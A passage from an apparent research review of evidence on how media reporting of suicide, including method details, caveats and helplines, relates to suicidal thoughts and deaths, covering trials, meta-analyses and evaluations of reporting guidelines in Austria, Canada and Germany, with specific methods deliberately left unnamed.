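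The fall in suicidal thoughts is about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 for all readers in the pooled analysis. Ten short posts are unlikely to work that much better than full articles and documentaries. A more probable explanation is that some people gave the answers the posts suggested. They read that life was worth living and then reported, for the second time in one sitting, how important their reasons for living were. The sample may also have contributed, because the researchers recruited partly through one author's contacts and analysed only the 354 people who finished, out of 1,025 who opened the invitation.

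### Prevalence, prevention and help

A well-intentioned message can still make suicide seem normal. In *The Role of the Narrative in Educative Suicide Awareness Materials*, Till, Arendt and colleagues (2024) assigned 334 people to read one of three educational articles or an unrelated one. One of the educational articles stressed how common suicide is, the second described professional help, and the third explained how everyone can help prevent suicide.

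Besides using questionnaires, Till and colleagues measured which concepts came to mind more readily. Articles about help had this effect on "helping" and the idea that suicide is preventable. The article on prevalence tended to have the same effect on potentially harmful concepts related to suicide. This fits Cialdini's argument about descriptive norms, but it was only a tendency, and the researchers did not show that the article made anyone more suicidal.

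Avoiding a headline that stresses how common suicide is may not stop an article from giving that impression. In *The impact of educative news articles about suicide prevention*, 425 people read either an unrelated article or one of two versions of an expert article. The headline and highlighted quotations stressed that suicide is preventable in one version and that it is prevalent in the other. Both versions made readers think suicide was more common, with no difference between the two. Neither affected suicidal thoughts, stigma or the intention to seek help. Perhaps any article about preventing suicide implies that suicide is common.

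Other impersonal material has done better. *Effect of Educative Suicide Prevention News Articles Featuring Experts* (2018) reports a trial with 545 adults. Suicidal thoughts fell by 0.16 standard deviations after participants read an interview with an expert, and by 0.25 when the expert also disclosed past suicidal thoughts. The difference between the two interviews was not statistically significant. In *Effects of Awareness Material on Suicide-Related Knowledge*, material that corrected common myths about suicide increased readers' knowledge, which made them more willing to help others. The myths concerned suicidal people and how to help them, so correcting them required no details about suicide methods.

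### The missing comparison

The main trials can be set beside the question about cautioned detail as follows.

| Trial | Who took part | What they received | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anestis and colleagues | Adults, some with a past attempt | A story that broke guidelines, a cleaned-up version, or a cancer story | No difference in the expected likelihood of an attempt |
| Williams and Witte | People with no past attempt | A mild story, the same story with sources of help, or an unrelated one | Almost no effect |
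| Williams | Students, very few with a past attempt | Four graphic stories or four neutral ones | Lower mood, no change in suicidal thoughts |
| Niederkrotenthaler and Till | Adults with recent suicidal thoughts or attempts | A recovery story, an expert interview, or an unrelated article | A small benefit from the recovery story |

No trial gave operational detail to people at risk, with or without a caveat, because doing so would be unethical. Arendt and colleagues point out that trials also cannot use suicide as an outcome, so even trials of helpful messages must rely on questionnaires, and a fall in suicidal thoughts may not change behaviour.

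The evidence is lopsided because researchers can test the caveat on the people it is meant for, but can test the dangerous content only in a mild form or on people who are unlikely to act on it. Adding the two results together would not give the effect of method details accompanied by a caveat, because someone searching for a method may read the details and skip the message of hope.

### Asking about suicidal thoughts

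Reviews of the research have not found that asking someone about suicide plants the idea, though people often fear that it does. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, and none had found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. DeCou and Schumann (2018) reached a similar conclusion in a meta-analysis, *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* ("iatrogenic" harm is harm caused by care itself). In another meta-analysis, *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018) found that suicidal thoughts fell slightly after people took part in such research, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. In studies that had no comparison group of people who weren't asked, some of this fall may reflect the passage of time.

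The best-known experiment, *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (Gould, Marrocco and colleagues, 2005), surveyed 2,342 students at six American high schools. Half of the students answered questions about suicide in the first survey, while the other half served as a control group. Both groups answered the questions in a second survey two days later. In that survey, 4.7% of the students who had already been asked about suicide reported suicidal thoughts since the first survey, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among students who had attempted suicide before, those who had been asked in the first survey appeared less suicidal than those who had not.

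This is good evidence that raising the subject is safe, and avoiding the question for fear of contagion would be a mistake. The evidence does not extend to describing a method. "Are you thinking about suicide?" mentions a topic that practically everyone knows about, and contains no operational detail or claim about effectiveness. It also invites the person to talk and lets the asker respond to the answer. A list of methods followed by a helpline number is also about suicide, but it gives the reader information about methods, and its writer learns nothing about the reader.

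Some standard assessments also ask whether the person has thought about how they might attempt suicide. This question can be open, so that the person names the method and the clinician doesn't have to suggest one.

### Counselling on access to lethal means

The answer to that question can start lethal-means counselling. The clinician asks whether the person can get hold of the means they have considered, then works out with them, and often with their family, how to put those means out of reach. The reasoning is that many suicidal crises are short, so even a delay can save a life.

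Here, talking about a method is part of the protection. In the earlier model, *a* is 1 because someone who has already named the means has the detail anyway, so counselling is worthwhile if it prevents any harm. This would not hold if the clinician suggested means the person had not thought of.

The evidence for counselling is encouraging but mostly not from randomised trials. Runyan, Becker and colleagues followed up 114 families after a hospital visit (*Lethal Means Counseling for Parents of Youth Seeking Emergency Care for Suicidality*, 2016). About 76% of the parents said all medicines in the home were now locked away, compared with fewer than 10% at the time of the visit. The study had no comparison group, and parents may have exaggerated what they had done.

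Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) measured suicidal behaviour over six months in *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients Treated in the Emergency Department*. A safety plan lists a person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, and ends with steps to limit access to lethal means. Among 1,640 patients, about 3% of those who made a plan and received follow-up calls showed such behaviour, compared with about 5% under usual care. The two groups attended different hospitals, and much of the benefit may have come from the calls or from parts of the plan other than the steps on lethal means.

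Counselling parents involves naming broad classes of means of suicide, such as medicines, that they may not have thought to secure. The information goes to someone who can use it to protect the person at risk. It can stay very general, because a parent needs to know what to lock away but not how much of it would be dangerous.

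## Deaths after media reports of suicide

Researchers have also looked for the effects of media reports in mortality records. According to *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* (Sisask and Värnik, 2012), the idea that newspapers spread suicide dates back to nineteenth-century medicine. The sociologist David Phillips later named it the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel. Young men across Europe reportedly copied the hero's suicide.

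Mortality records include the vulnerable people whom most trials exclude. But nobody knows which of the people who died had seen a report, or what they would have done without it.

### How researchers link deaths to a report

The simplest design compares the number of suicides before and after a report. If 100 people died by suicide in the four weeks before and 113 in the four weeks after, the rate ratio is 1.13. This is weak evidence that the report caused the increase, because suicides also vary with the season and the economy. Some researchers therefore compare several regions, or several reports published at different times, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

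An interrupted time series uses a longer run of daily, weekly or monthly counts. Researchers estimate the trend and the seasonal pattern, calculate the number of deaths expected without the report, and compare it with the actual number. If they expected 105 deaths because suicides usually rise at that time of year, 113 deaths would give a rate ratio of only 1.08.

Neither design rules out another cause that coincides with the report. Celebrity suicides are especially hard to study because almost everyone hears about them, from a friend if not from a newspaper, and no study can compare one that the media reported with one that they ignored. A rise in deaths therefore reflects the news as a whole, including any grief it causes, and is weak evidence about the effect of any particular sentence in the coverage.

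Newspaper blackouts come closer to testing the effect of not reporting suicides. Sisask and Värnik list an American study from 1970 in which fewer women died by suicide during a blackout. An earlier study by the same researcher found no significant change in suicides after newspaper reports.

### Celebrity suicides

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) is the most careful summary of this research. It covers 31 studies of non-fictional reports, each with a follow-up of two months or less, and bases its main estimates on the 20 with the lower risk of bias.

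| What the media reported | Studies | Deaths counted | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | 14 | All suicides | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) |
| The method a celebrity used | 11 | Suicides by that method | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) |
| One more article about suicide of any kind | 5 | All suicides | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) |

The last figure is the effect of a single extra article, usually measured on the following day, so it doesn't show that ordinary reporting is harmless. If the effects of articles multiply, 20 more articles would give a rate ratio of about 1.04, with a range from 0.94 to 1.17. On these data, a burst of ordinary coverage could have the same effect as a celebrity's suicide, or it could prevent some deaths. These studies also mixed stories of recovery with graphic accounts of deaths, which may have opposite effects.

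The estimate of 1.13 is more reliable but may be somewhat too high. None of the 20 studies had a low risk of bias, mainly because other events could have influenced the number of suicides. Adding studies with a serious risk of bias lowered the estimate to 1.10, as did keeping only one of the three studies about the same entertainer.

There were also signs of publication bias. Small studies should scatter evenly around the true effect, but studies with weak or null results seemed to be missing. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is too high if such studies exist but were never published. They found no similar sign for suicides by the same method, though 11 studies are too few to be confident about this.

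About 84% of the variation in the main analysis reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Studies of entertainers gave an average rate ratio of 1.17, compared with 1.08 for other celebrities, some of whom were regional politicians few people would have known. There is probably no single effect of a celebrity suicide, and 1.13 is an average over very different events.

The rise in suicides by the same method is the best evidence here that readers take something specific from a report, but it can't explain the whole increase in suicides. Suppose the celebrity's method normally accounts for a fifth of suicides. A 30% rise in that method would increase the total by only 6%, so for the total to rise by 13%, suicides by other methods would also have to rise by almost 9%. This comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of studies. Still, it suggests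 that celebrity suicides have a broader effect, perhaps because people identify with the celebrity or come to see suicide as a more acceptable response to their problems.

The estimate of 1.30 also does not measure the effect of learning about an unfamiliar method. The meta-analysis excluded studies of emerging methods that had accounted for fewer than 5% of suicides before the coverage began, and new information should matter most for these methods. Adults already knew about most of the remaining methods, so the reports drew their attention to a method more than they taught them about it. Bostrom called this an attention hazard.

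### The case against a Werther effect

In several countries, journalists have resisted reporting guidelines, arguing that the evidence for a Werther effect is too weak. Their best support comes from the sociologist Steven Stack, who combined findings from 55 studies of non-fictional reports. Only 36% of the findings showed an effect.

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, who include Stack, reply that this earlier review had no clear criteria for including studies, ignored their quality, and may have counted the same deaths more than once. It also recorded only whether suicides had increased, not by how much. This last point seems the most important. If every report raised suicides by 5%, and every study had a one-in-three chance of detecting this, only about a third of the findings would be positive. If there were no effect, only a few per cent of studies should find a significant increase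 by chance. The 36% figure is therefore poor evidence against a small effect, although selective publication could have inflated it.

Sisask and Värnik's review gives a more favourable count. Of 56 papers, only four found no significant association, and another five had doubtful or inconsistent results. But all four null results date from before 1990, and the reviewers warn that later researchers may not have reported theirs. One of the papers, a 2005 re-analysis of two classic studies, only partly supported the Werther effect. Another found that a celebrity's suicide led to more calls to crisis lines but not to the expected rise in suicides.

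The later deaths often resemble the reported one, which is perhaps the best reply to the sceptics. Sisask and Värnik cite several studies in which the increase was largest among people of the same sex or a similar age. A recession or a change of season might raise suicides overall, but would be unlikely to concentrate the rise in the method, sex and age group that newspapers had just described. The resemblance therefore makes some influence from the news very likely. It is weaker evidence that more people died, because a report could also change the method used by people who would have died anyway.

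### What the articles contained

None of the studies in the meta-analysis separated articles that followed reporting guidelines from those that broke them. A team in Toronto tried to, coding 6,367 articles about suicide from 13 publications between 2011 and 2014. They compared suicides in Toronto in the week starting on the day of publication with those in an earlier week that ended eight days before publication. They left the gap because other media might already have reported the same death.

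The table gives the results for single elements. An odds ratio of 1.36 means that the odds of a rise in suicides were 36% higher after articles with the element than after articles without it, not that deaths rose by 36%. In both columns, a number above 1 indicates a worse outcome.

| Element | Articles | Odds ratio for a rise in deaths | Odds ratio for no fall in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method in headline | 225 | 1.36 (1.04–1.77) | 1.31 (0.99–1.72) |
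| Method in text | 3,153 | 1.11 (1.00–1.22) | 1.10 (0.99–1.21) |
| Method described in detail | 812 | 1.13 (0.98–1.31) | 1.04 (0.90–1.21) |
| One less common class of method | 346 | 1.47 (1.19–1.83) | 1.72 (1.36–2.17) |
| Statement that suicide is inevitable | 44 | 1.86 (1.02–3.41) | 1.57 (0.83–2.96) |
| Community resources | 123 | 0.82 (0.57–1.18) | 0.74 (0.52–1.05) |
| Message of hope | 282 | 0.94 (0.74–1.19) | 1.03 (0.81–1.31) |
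| Warning signs | 67 | 1.18 (0.73–1.91) | 1.15 (0.70–1.89) |

Putting a method in the headline seems worse than mentioning it in the text, possibly because many people read only headlines. There is little sign that describing a method in detail is worse than mentioning it. This is only weak evidence against operational detail being the main hazard, because newspapers rarely print real instructions, and detail about a familiar method may add little to what readers already know. The category of less common methods has one of the worst results in the table, which fits the idea that new information matters more.

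The elements that resemble caveats have no clear effect. Community resources look the most promising, but only 2% of the articles included them, and the result is consistent with anything from a large benefit to a small harm. Journalists who add a helpline may also write more carefully in other ways. The researchers did not test whether a protective element reduced the effect of a harmful one in the same article.

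The positive results are also open to doubt. The researchers tested each of 35 supposedly harmful or protective elements in two ways, without adjusting for the number of tests. Chance alone would make three or four of these 70 results statistically significant. More than a dozen were, but the articles are not independent observations. Toronto had 947 suicides in four years, or four to five a week, while the publications ran more than four of these articles a day. All the articles from one day share the same outcome, and a single death could turn "no change" into "a rise". The confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

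Such estimates can be unstable. Articles about one class of method had an odds ratio of 2.47 for a rise in deaths in 2011 and 2012, but 0.83 in the next two years.

Articles that mentioned two other classes of method appeared protective, with odds ratios of 0.62 and 0.63 after adjustment for other elements, as did articles that described the dead person unfavourably (0.54). The researchers suggest that some accounts deter readers, and that people who copy certain methods are more likely to survive and receive care. These explanations are plausible, but a team that tests this many elements can usually think of a reason for whichever ones turn out to be significant. A larger number of recent articles about suicide was also associated with slightly fewer deaths, which is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that more coverage is worse.

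An Austrian team had used a similar method in 2010 on 497 articles that 11 newspapers published over six months. They matched each article to changes in the suicide rate in the regions where at least a tenth of the population read the newspaper. Suicides tended to fall after articles about someone who had considered suicide but had not attempted it, which the team named the Papageno effect, based on 26 articles. Suicides tended to rise after repeated reports of the same death and after articles that repeated myths about suicide, though there were only 11 of these myth articles. The suicide rate did not detectably change after the 33 articles that corrected myths or the 107 that described a method step by step.

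Suicides tended to rise after articles that included caveats such as quotes from experts (a correlation of 0.13) or contact details for a support service (0.10). The team also sorted articles into types. The type with the most recommended elements, almost four per article, usually quoted an expert, corrected myths and listed sources of help. The weekly suicide rate rose by an average of 0.13 per 100,000 after these articles, compared with 0.04 after all articles. It fell by 0.08 after stories of people who had come through a crisis.

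These correlations don't show that helplines cause suicides. They were tiny, and once the team adjusted for other features of the articles, neither was statistically significant, although the one for contact details came close. The researchers point out that the expert articles tended to claim that social problems were getting worse and to use absolute terms, which may have undone any benefit. Newspapers may also turn to experts when suicides are already rising. Still, the results undermine the assumption that responsible elements make an article safe. Contact details were associated with more deaths in Austria and community resources with fewer in Toronto, and neither result is reliable enough to outweigh the other.

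A more recent study suggests that even restrained articles might have an effect. *Sex and age differences in the association between routine suicide newspaper reporting* (Emura, Kanata and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,205 articles in four Japanese newspapers and 1,081 admissions to a Tokyo hospital after suicide attempts. None of the articles glorified suicide, and fewer than 8% implied a simple reason for it. Even so, admissions averaged 3.01 in the week before publication and 3.37 in the week after.

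The increase was largest after reports of rarely mentioned methods. Admissions of women rose by 1.19 a week after these reports, compared with 0.03 after reports that mentioned no method. However, only 47 articles covered rarely mentioned methods. After articles that mentioned no method, admissions of women and men combined rose by about 0.33, almost the same as the average for all articles, so leaving out the method made little visible difference overall.

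About two thirds of the patients had taken an overdose, a method the newspapers hardly ever reported, so most had not copied what they might have read. If the articles caused the extra admissions, it was probably by bringing suicide to mind rather than by teaching anyone how to attempt it. But the study covered only one hospital, and many of the weeks it compared overlapped, so the increase is less certain than the reported significance levels imply.

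### A television drama with a warning

An episode of a British hospital drama came closer to testing the effect of detail accompanied by a caveat. In November 1996, 12.8 million people watched the episode, in which a man was taken to hospital after poisoning himself with a particular drug. He collapsed and vomited blood. A nurse told him that he should have come in earlier because the drug went on destroying an organ, and a doctor later told his wife that the damage was severe and the outlook poor. The episode made it clear that this was a terrible thing to do. The script mentioned the amount he had taken, although O'Connor, Deeks and colleagues (1999) note that it did not specify the smallest harmful dose or how long someone could safely delay treatment.

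Hawton, Simkin and colleagues (1999) had learned about the episode in advance, so they could collect data from 49 hospitals for three weeks before and three weeks after the broadcast. The number of patients who had poisoned themselves rose 17% above its earlier level in the first week after the broadcast (95% confidence interval 7% to 28%), was 9% above it in the second (0% to 19%), and was back to normal by the third. Cases involving the drug in the story rose by 19% and then 23%. The researchers found no increase in deaths from the drug, but such deaths were too rare for the study to detect a small increase.

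The study also used questionnaires on 1,047 patients. Among patients who watched the programme, the share who had used the drug doubled after the episode, with little change among other patients. Of the 32 patients in the first week who said they had seen the episode, a fifth said it had influenced their decision to poison themselves, and 17% said it had influenced their choice of drug. Some had learned from the episode what to take, while others had avoided the drug because of the damage they had seen it do.

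So the same warning put some people off and gave others an idea. This is a difficulty for caveats that describe how dangerous something is, because someone who wants to die may read "this drug causes terrible damage" as a claim that the drug is effective rather than a reason to avoid it.

The figures suggest that something besides the episode contributed to the overall increase in patients. If the increase had consisted entirely of people who watched the episode, viewers should have gone from 16% of patients to about 28%, but they made up only 18%. However, some people may have heard about the story from friends, and the questionnaires missed almost half of the patients. Veysey and Kamanyire were among the doctors who wrote letters criticising the study's design and conclusions, and Hawton and colleagues replied with further evidence. The change in the choice of drug is more persuasive evidence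 of the episode's influence than the increase in patients, because another cause would have had to affect viewers and not others.

The study also can't show whether the warning helped, because there was no version of the episode without the consequences. The increase might have been larger without the nurse and the doctor. But the warning, though vivid, probably did not cancel the effect of the story it was part of.

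Studies of other fictional stories have given mixed results. *The impact of suicide in television movies* (1986) reports on four films broadcast in the New York area. Hospitals recorded an average of 22 suicide attempts by teenagers in the two weeks after a film, compared with 14 in the two weeks before, and there were more deaths than expected after three films. Hawton and colleagues note that recent British studies had found either no effect or an unclear one.

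### Switching methods or more deaths

If a report only leads people to switch methods, which researchers call method substitution, the harm may be much smaller than the rise in suicides by the new method suggests. To test for substitution, researchers need to look at suicides by the new method, suicides by all other methods, and the total.

In 1991, a best-selling American manual recommended particular suicide methods to people with terminal illnesses. Unlike a newspaper report, it was written as instructions. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) found that suicides by one of its methods increased substantially in New York City over the following year, while the overall suicide rate did not change significantly. A national study in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* (1994) compared 1991 with 1990. Suicides by that method rose 31%, from 334 to 437, and those by another method in the manual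 rose 5%, from 3,143 to 3,314. The national total did not change.

The most obvious explanation is that people switched methods, which may be right, but the total number of suicides is a very insensitive test of this. The two increases add up to 274 deaths, and the United States had about 30,000 suicides a year at the time. Even if all 274 deaths were additional, the total would have risen by less than 1%, which normal yearly variation could easily hide. The manual almost certainly changed how some people died, but the data don't show how many of them would have lived without it.

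Methods that spread widely allow a better test, because they account for enough deaths to affect the total number of suicides. *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) covers three methods that were new or rare when they began to spread. The table gives the change in the suicide rate among men, in deaths per 100,000 a year.

| Place and period | New method | All other methods | All suicides |
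|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1919–1935 | +7.4 | −0.9 | +6.5 |
| England and Wales, 1975–1992 | +3.7 | −0.9 | +2.8 |
| Taiwan, 1999–2006 | +10.9 | +3.1 | +14.0 |

If men had only switched methods, suicides by other methods would have fallen by as much as suicides by the new method rose. In England and Wales, the fall was only an eighth to a quarter as large as the rise, and in Taiwan suicides by other methods increased. Women's suicides followed the same pattern in two of the periods. In the other, from 1975 to 1992, the total number of suicides among women fell steeply. Few women used the new method, and suicides by other methods fell by ten times as much as suicides by the new method rose, so switching can't explain the fall.

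This is fairly strong evidence against complete substitution, but the total might have risen anyway. Taiwan's overall suicide rate had been rising since 1992, seven years before the new method began to spread, and did not rise faster once it had. Thomas and colleagues think the rise might include both extra deaths and some switching between methods. They consider switching the less likely explanation, because suicides by other methods had stopped rising quickly in 1997, two years before the new method began to spread. Taiwan was also in a recession for part of this time, and recessions can raise suicide rates regardless of media coverage.

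Chang, Chen and colleagues (2014) tracked the spread of the same method in five East Asian societies. In Hong Kong, it accounted for one death in 1997. Local newspapers reported a case in detail in November 1998, and the next year 149 people died this way, 15% of all suicides. The method started to spread in Taiwan about two years after Hong Kong, in Japan about four, and in South Korea about nine. Some of this spread must have happened by word of mouth, and later online. But few people had used the method before, so nearly everyone who died this way must have learned of it from someone, directly or indirectly. Few cases show more clearly that naming a method can increase *a*, the share of at-risk people who have the means to act.

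The effect on total suicides varied. In Hong Kong and Taiwan, overall rates rose while the method was spreading and fell once its use declined. In Japan, the overall rate stayed roughly level as the new method spread and other methods declined, and Chang and colleagues found signs that men were switching methods. South Korea's overall rate rose steadily throughout the period, and the trend did not change when the method arrived in 2007. In Singapore, the method remained rare and the overall rate fell. The death records group this method with some related ones, which affects the Japanese figures in particular.

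Liu, Beautrais and colleagues (2007) studied suicides in Hong Kong and urban Taiwan between 1997 and 2002. They found that suicides by the new method increased rapidly without a matching fall in suicides by older methods, and concluded that the method and its wide media coverage may have contributed to the rise in suicides.

Researchers have also tested substitution in the opposite direction, by checking whether people switch to other methods when one becomes less common. In Taiwan, suicides by one class of method fell sharply between 1983 and 1993, and a study found no compensating rise in any other, in either sex or any age group. In England and Wales, suicides fell after a common method became unavailable, though a later analysis found that increases in another method partly offset the fall among women and younger men.

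Thomas and colleagues used the British fall to estimate roughly how many deaths a new method adds. Overall suicides had fallen by about 30% once the old method was gone, so they assumed that 30% of people who died by a new method would otherwise have lived. That gives between 205 and 312 additional deaths a year, depending on the epidemic. The 30% assumption is probably too low, because it was a share of all suicides rather than of suicides by the old method. If the old method had accounted for half of all suicides, a 30% fall in the total would mean that 60% of the people who would have used it did not switch to another method.

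## What reporting guidelines say, and what happened where they were adopted

Suicide-prevention groups have tried to reduce these deaths by persuading journalists to report suicides differently. The best-known guidelines are in the World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023), the fourth version of a handbook for media professionals. It lists six things to do and eight to avoid. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, one of the handbook's two lead experts, also led the meta-analysis of media reports and several trials of recovery stories, so the handbook and the evidence behind it are not independent.

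### Leaving out the method and adding help

The World Health Organization tells journalists not to describe the method used in a suicide. For deaths involving drugs, it warns against reporting the brand, type, quantity or combination, or how the person obtained them. It asks for extra care when a method is rare, because a report may lead other people to try it. A rare method also makes a death seem more newsworthy, which gives editors more reason to describe it.

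The guidelines make an exception for journalists who decide to mention the method anyway, who should do so only once, in the middle of the story and in the most general terms possible, and keep it out of the headline and opening paragraph. This treats naming the method as less serious than explaining how to use it, and treats prominence as a hazard in itself, in line with Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard.

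The organisation recommends putting information about where to get help at the end of a story or, preferably, at the beginning. It cites no trial comparing the two placements, but the preference makes sense because many readers never reach the end of an article. It also recommends listing only a few services, since a long list can overwhelm readers, and checking regularly that the contact details still work.

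The handbook also recommends leading with facts about suicide rather than myths, on the grounds that people tend to recall the myths from "myths versus facts" stories. But its appendix of common myths prints each myth above the corresponding fact. The laboratory experiments on corrections suggest this order probably does little harm, at least to what readers believe.

Journalists are supposed to follow two separate rules, one on describing methods and one on telling readers where to get help. The World Health Organization wants help information in every story about suicide, including those that leave out the method, and nowhere suggests that a helpline number makes it acceptable to describe the method. An editor who prints the detail and adds a helpline number still breaks the rule on methods. Of the five conditions set out at the start, the WHO recommends the caveat without detail.

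### Vienna and the rest of Austria

The evidence that guidelines save lives comes largely from Vienna. From 1984, a growing number of people there attempted suicide at one kind of public site, and newspapers covered the cases dramatically. In mid-1987, the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and presented them to the press. The World Health Organization reports that suicides at these sites then fell by 75% and the city's overall suicide rate by 20%.

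The original papers support the first figure. Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess (1994) reported a 75% fall in the second half of 1987, which lasted five years. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* (1998), counted suicides and attempts together and found a fall of more than 80%, from 19 people in the first half of the year to 3 in the second. If the risk had been the same in both halves, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

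The 20% figure is harder to support. The abstracts of the two papers give no figure for the whole city, and the sites alone can't account for it. A fall from 19 to 3 in half a year equals 32 fewer acts a year, not all of which would have been fatal. Austria's suicide rate was then above 20 per 100,000, so a city of 1.5 million people would have had at least 300 suicides a year, and 20% of that is 60. Roughly half or more of the citywide fall must therefore have involved other methods. More careful reporting in general might explain this, but Austria's overall suicide rate also began a long decline in 1987, which may have had other causes.

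Even the fall at the sites might not be entirely due to the guidelines. The campaign began when the numbers were unusually high, so they might have fallen anyway, though this doesn't easily explain why they stayed low for years. Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr point out in *News for life* (2023) that the 1998 paper included no systematic analysis of the newspaper coverage, though a later Austrian study found that both the quality and quantity of reporting had changed. According to a scoping review published in 2024, the original researchers found no significant association between clusters of suicides and media reports. Sonneck had concluded in an earlier analysis that if reports influence suicides at all, the influence is substantial only for special methods.

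Several papers discuss Vienna, but they all concern the same event. The systematic review *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* found no other study of whether reporting guidance reduces suicides at a particular site.

It is also unclear which change in reporting Vienna tested. The World Health Organization describes a reduction in sensational coverage, and Thomas and colleagues describe a ban on reporting methods. Niederkrotenthaler and Kapitany (2026), in *Assisted suicide in Austria*, write that the media became more cautious about a new method. But the 1994 paper reports an agreement to abstain from reporting cases of suicide, and in 1988 the press reported no suicides at these sites. The comparison was therefore closer to one between sensational coverage and no coverage than to one between articles that included the method and articles that left it out. It provides almost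 no evidence on whether a helpline number would have helped, because there were hardly any articles that could have included one.

Austrian researchers later used a time series of annual suicides to estimate the guidelines' effect on the whole country. They estimated that the guidelines had prevented 81 suicides a year (95% confidence interval 13 to 149), a reduction of around 4% from the late 1980s, when Austria had about 2,000 suicides a year. When they divided the country into three areas by readership of the newspapers that had cooperated, they found that the fall came mainly from the area with the highest readership.

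This regional pattern is better evidence than the national total, because there is no obvious reason why the effects of an improving economy or better treatment would follow newspaper circulation. But the areas also differed in other ways, and three areas are too few to rule out a coincidence.

### Ontario and Toronto

Evaluations in Canada have been less encouraging. The Canadian Psychiatric Association published guidelines in 2009, and *Changes in Suicide Reporting Quality and Deaths in Ontario* compares reporting before and after in 988 articles that 12 publications ran between 2002 and 2015. Ten supposedly harmful elements became less common, including front-page stories, simplistic explanations and depictions of methods. Articles mentioned alternatives to suicide twice as often as before and included messages of hope four times as often. The number of suicides in Ontario did not detectably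 change. The researchers suggest that few journalists may have seen or applied the guidelines, though some must have changed what they wrote for the reporting to improve.

A more active campaign began in November 2015. Over several years, suicide experts held forums with journalists and editors, spoke at a journalists' conference, published updated guidelines and talked to many reporters individually. *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2024) compared articles in the Toronto media from the six years before the campaign with those from the three years after its main activities ended.

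| Element | Articles before (450) | Articles after (218) |
|---|---|---|
| Names the method in the text | 52.7% | 17.9% |
| Describes the method in detail | 12.0% | 17.0% |
| Gives a simplistic reason for the suicide | 8.7% | 20.6% |
| Lists community resources | 1.1% | 28.0% |
| Lists warning signs | 0.9% | 34.9% |
| Contains a message of hope | 4.2% | 11.0% |

Journalists seem to have found it easier to add protective elements than to remove the most dangerous one, detailed descriptions of the method. These became no less common, and the small increase could be due to chance. After the campaign, 39 articles named a method and 37 described one in detail, compared with 237 and 54 before it. If all the articles with detailed descriptions were also coded as naming a method, journalists had almost stopped mentioning methods in passing but continued to publish the details.

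The share of articles about a specific person's death or suicidal behaviour also fell, from 78% to 34%, so some of the fall in mentions of methods probably came from this change in subject rather than more careful reporting.

Average monthly suicides in Greater Toronto fell from 70.1 to 62.2. After adjustment for population, prices and unemployment, the time-series estimate was 5.4 fewer deaths a month, with a margin of error from about 12 fewer to one more. The later period included the first part of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have affected suicides in ways the adjustment missed. In the model, higher unemployment was associated with fewer suicides, the reverse of the usual pattern, perhaps because unemployment rose sharply during the pandemic.

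Sinyor and colleagues think the overall story may matter more than an article's individual elements. Of 3,065 articles from 2020 and 2021, 55% told the story of a death or an attempt, and fewer than 4% told one of survival. An article can include a helpline number and a list of warning signs, leave out the method, and still be mainly about someone who died.

Reporting elsewhere in Canada has improved too. *Good News?* (Whitley and Careau, 2025) followed 47 news sources from 2019 to 2023 and found that detailed descriptions of methods became less common. Help information became more common, but fewer than a third of articles included it in the final year. *Investigating the impact of parallel media engagement initiatives on suicide reporting*, a study of similar campaigns in Canada and Israel, found that 25% of articles in a Canadian broadsheet mentioned the method, compared with 65% in an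 Israeli tabloid. Reporting in both countries improved on most measures over time, so a campaign may improve reporting even when most articles still mention the method.

### Training newsrooms in Germany

A German campaign came closer to testing the rule on methods by itself. In 2019, Arendt and colleagues invited 63 newsrooms to take an online course built around a short video, and 22 took part. The video stressed leaving out the method and location, and encouraged stories about people who had come through a crisis. Such stories did not become more common, and made up only 3% of the 4,015 articles coded. So if the training prevented any deaths, it probably did so by getting newsrooms to leave out details.

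The number of articles that gave a suicide method or location fell by about half after each of the two rounds of training. But the drop occurred across the German press, with no general difference between newsrooms that had taken the course and those that had declined it. The advice may have spread between newsrooms, or there may have been fewer prominent suicides to report.

The researchers then looked at days with unusually many articles of this kind. Trained newsrooms had four such days before the first round and four after it, while the others had nine before and 15 after. The researchers reported a significant difference, but they used a test for paired observations, and these were not paired. Fisher's exact test, which suits such data, gives a p-value of about 0.68, so there is no good evidence of a difference.

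The evidence on deaths is no stronger. Suicides rose less in the five German states with participating local newsrooms than in the other 11, and Arendt and colleagues tentatively estimated that the training had prevented 17 deaths in a year. A second analysis in the same paper found that the gap between the two regions widened by 32 suicides a month, or almost 390 a year. The second figure is more than 20 times the first, which suggests that something other than training at 22 newsrooms was affecting the number of suicides.

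### Why these studies cannot show which rule works

Guidelines combine several rules, which makes it hard to tell which rule had an effect. In Vienna, the number of articles, their tone and their content changed together. In Toronto, journalists stopped mentioning methods in passing at about the same time as they began listing sources of help. If suicides fall after such a change, the cause might be the omission of methods, the addition of helplines, fewer stories, or some combination. One rule might even do harm that another rule's benefit outweighs. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare newsrooms that adopted different rules, or the same rules at different times, with enough deaths in the data to detect a difference.

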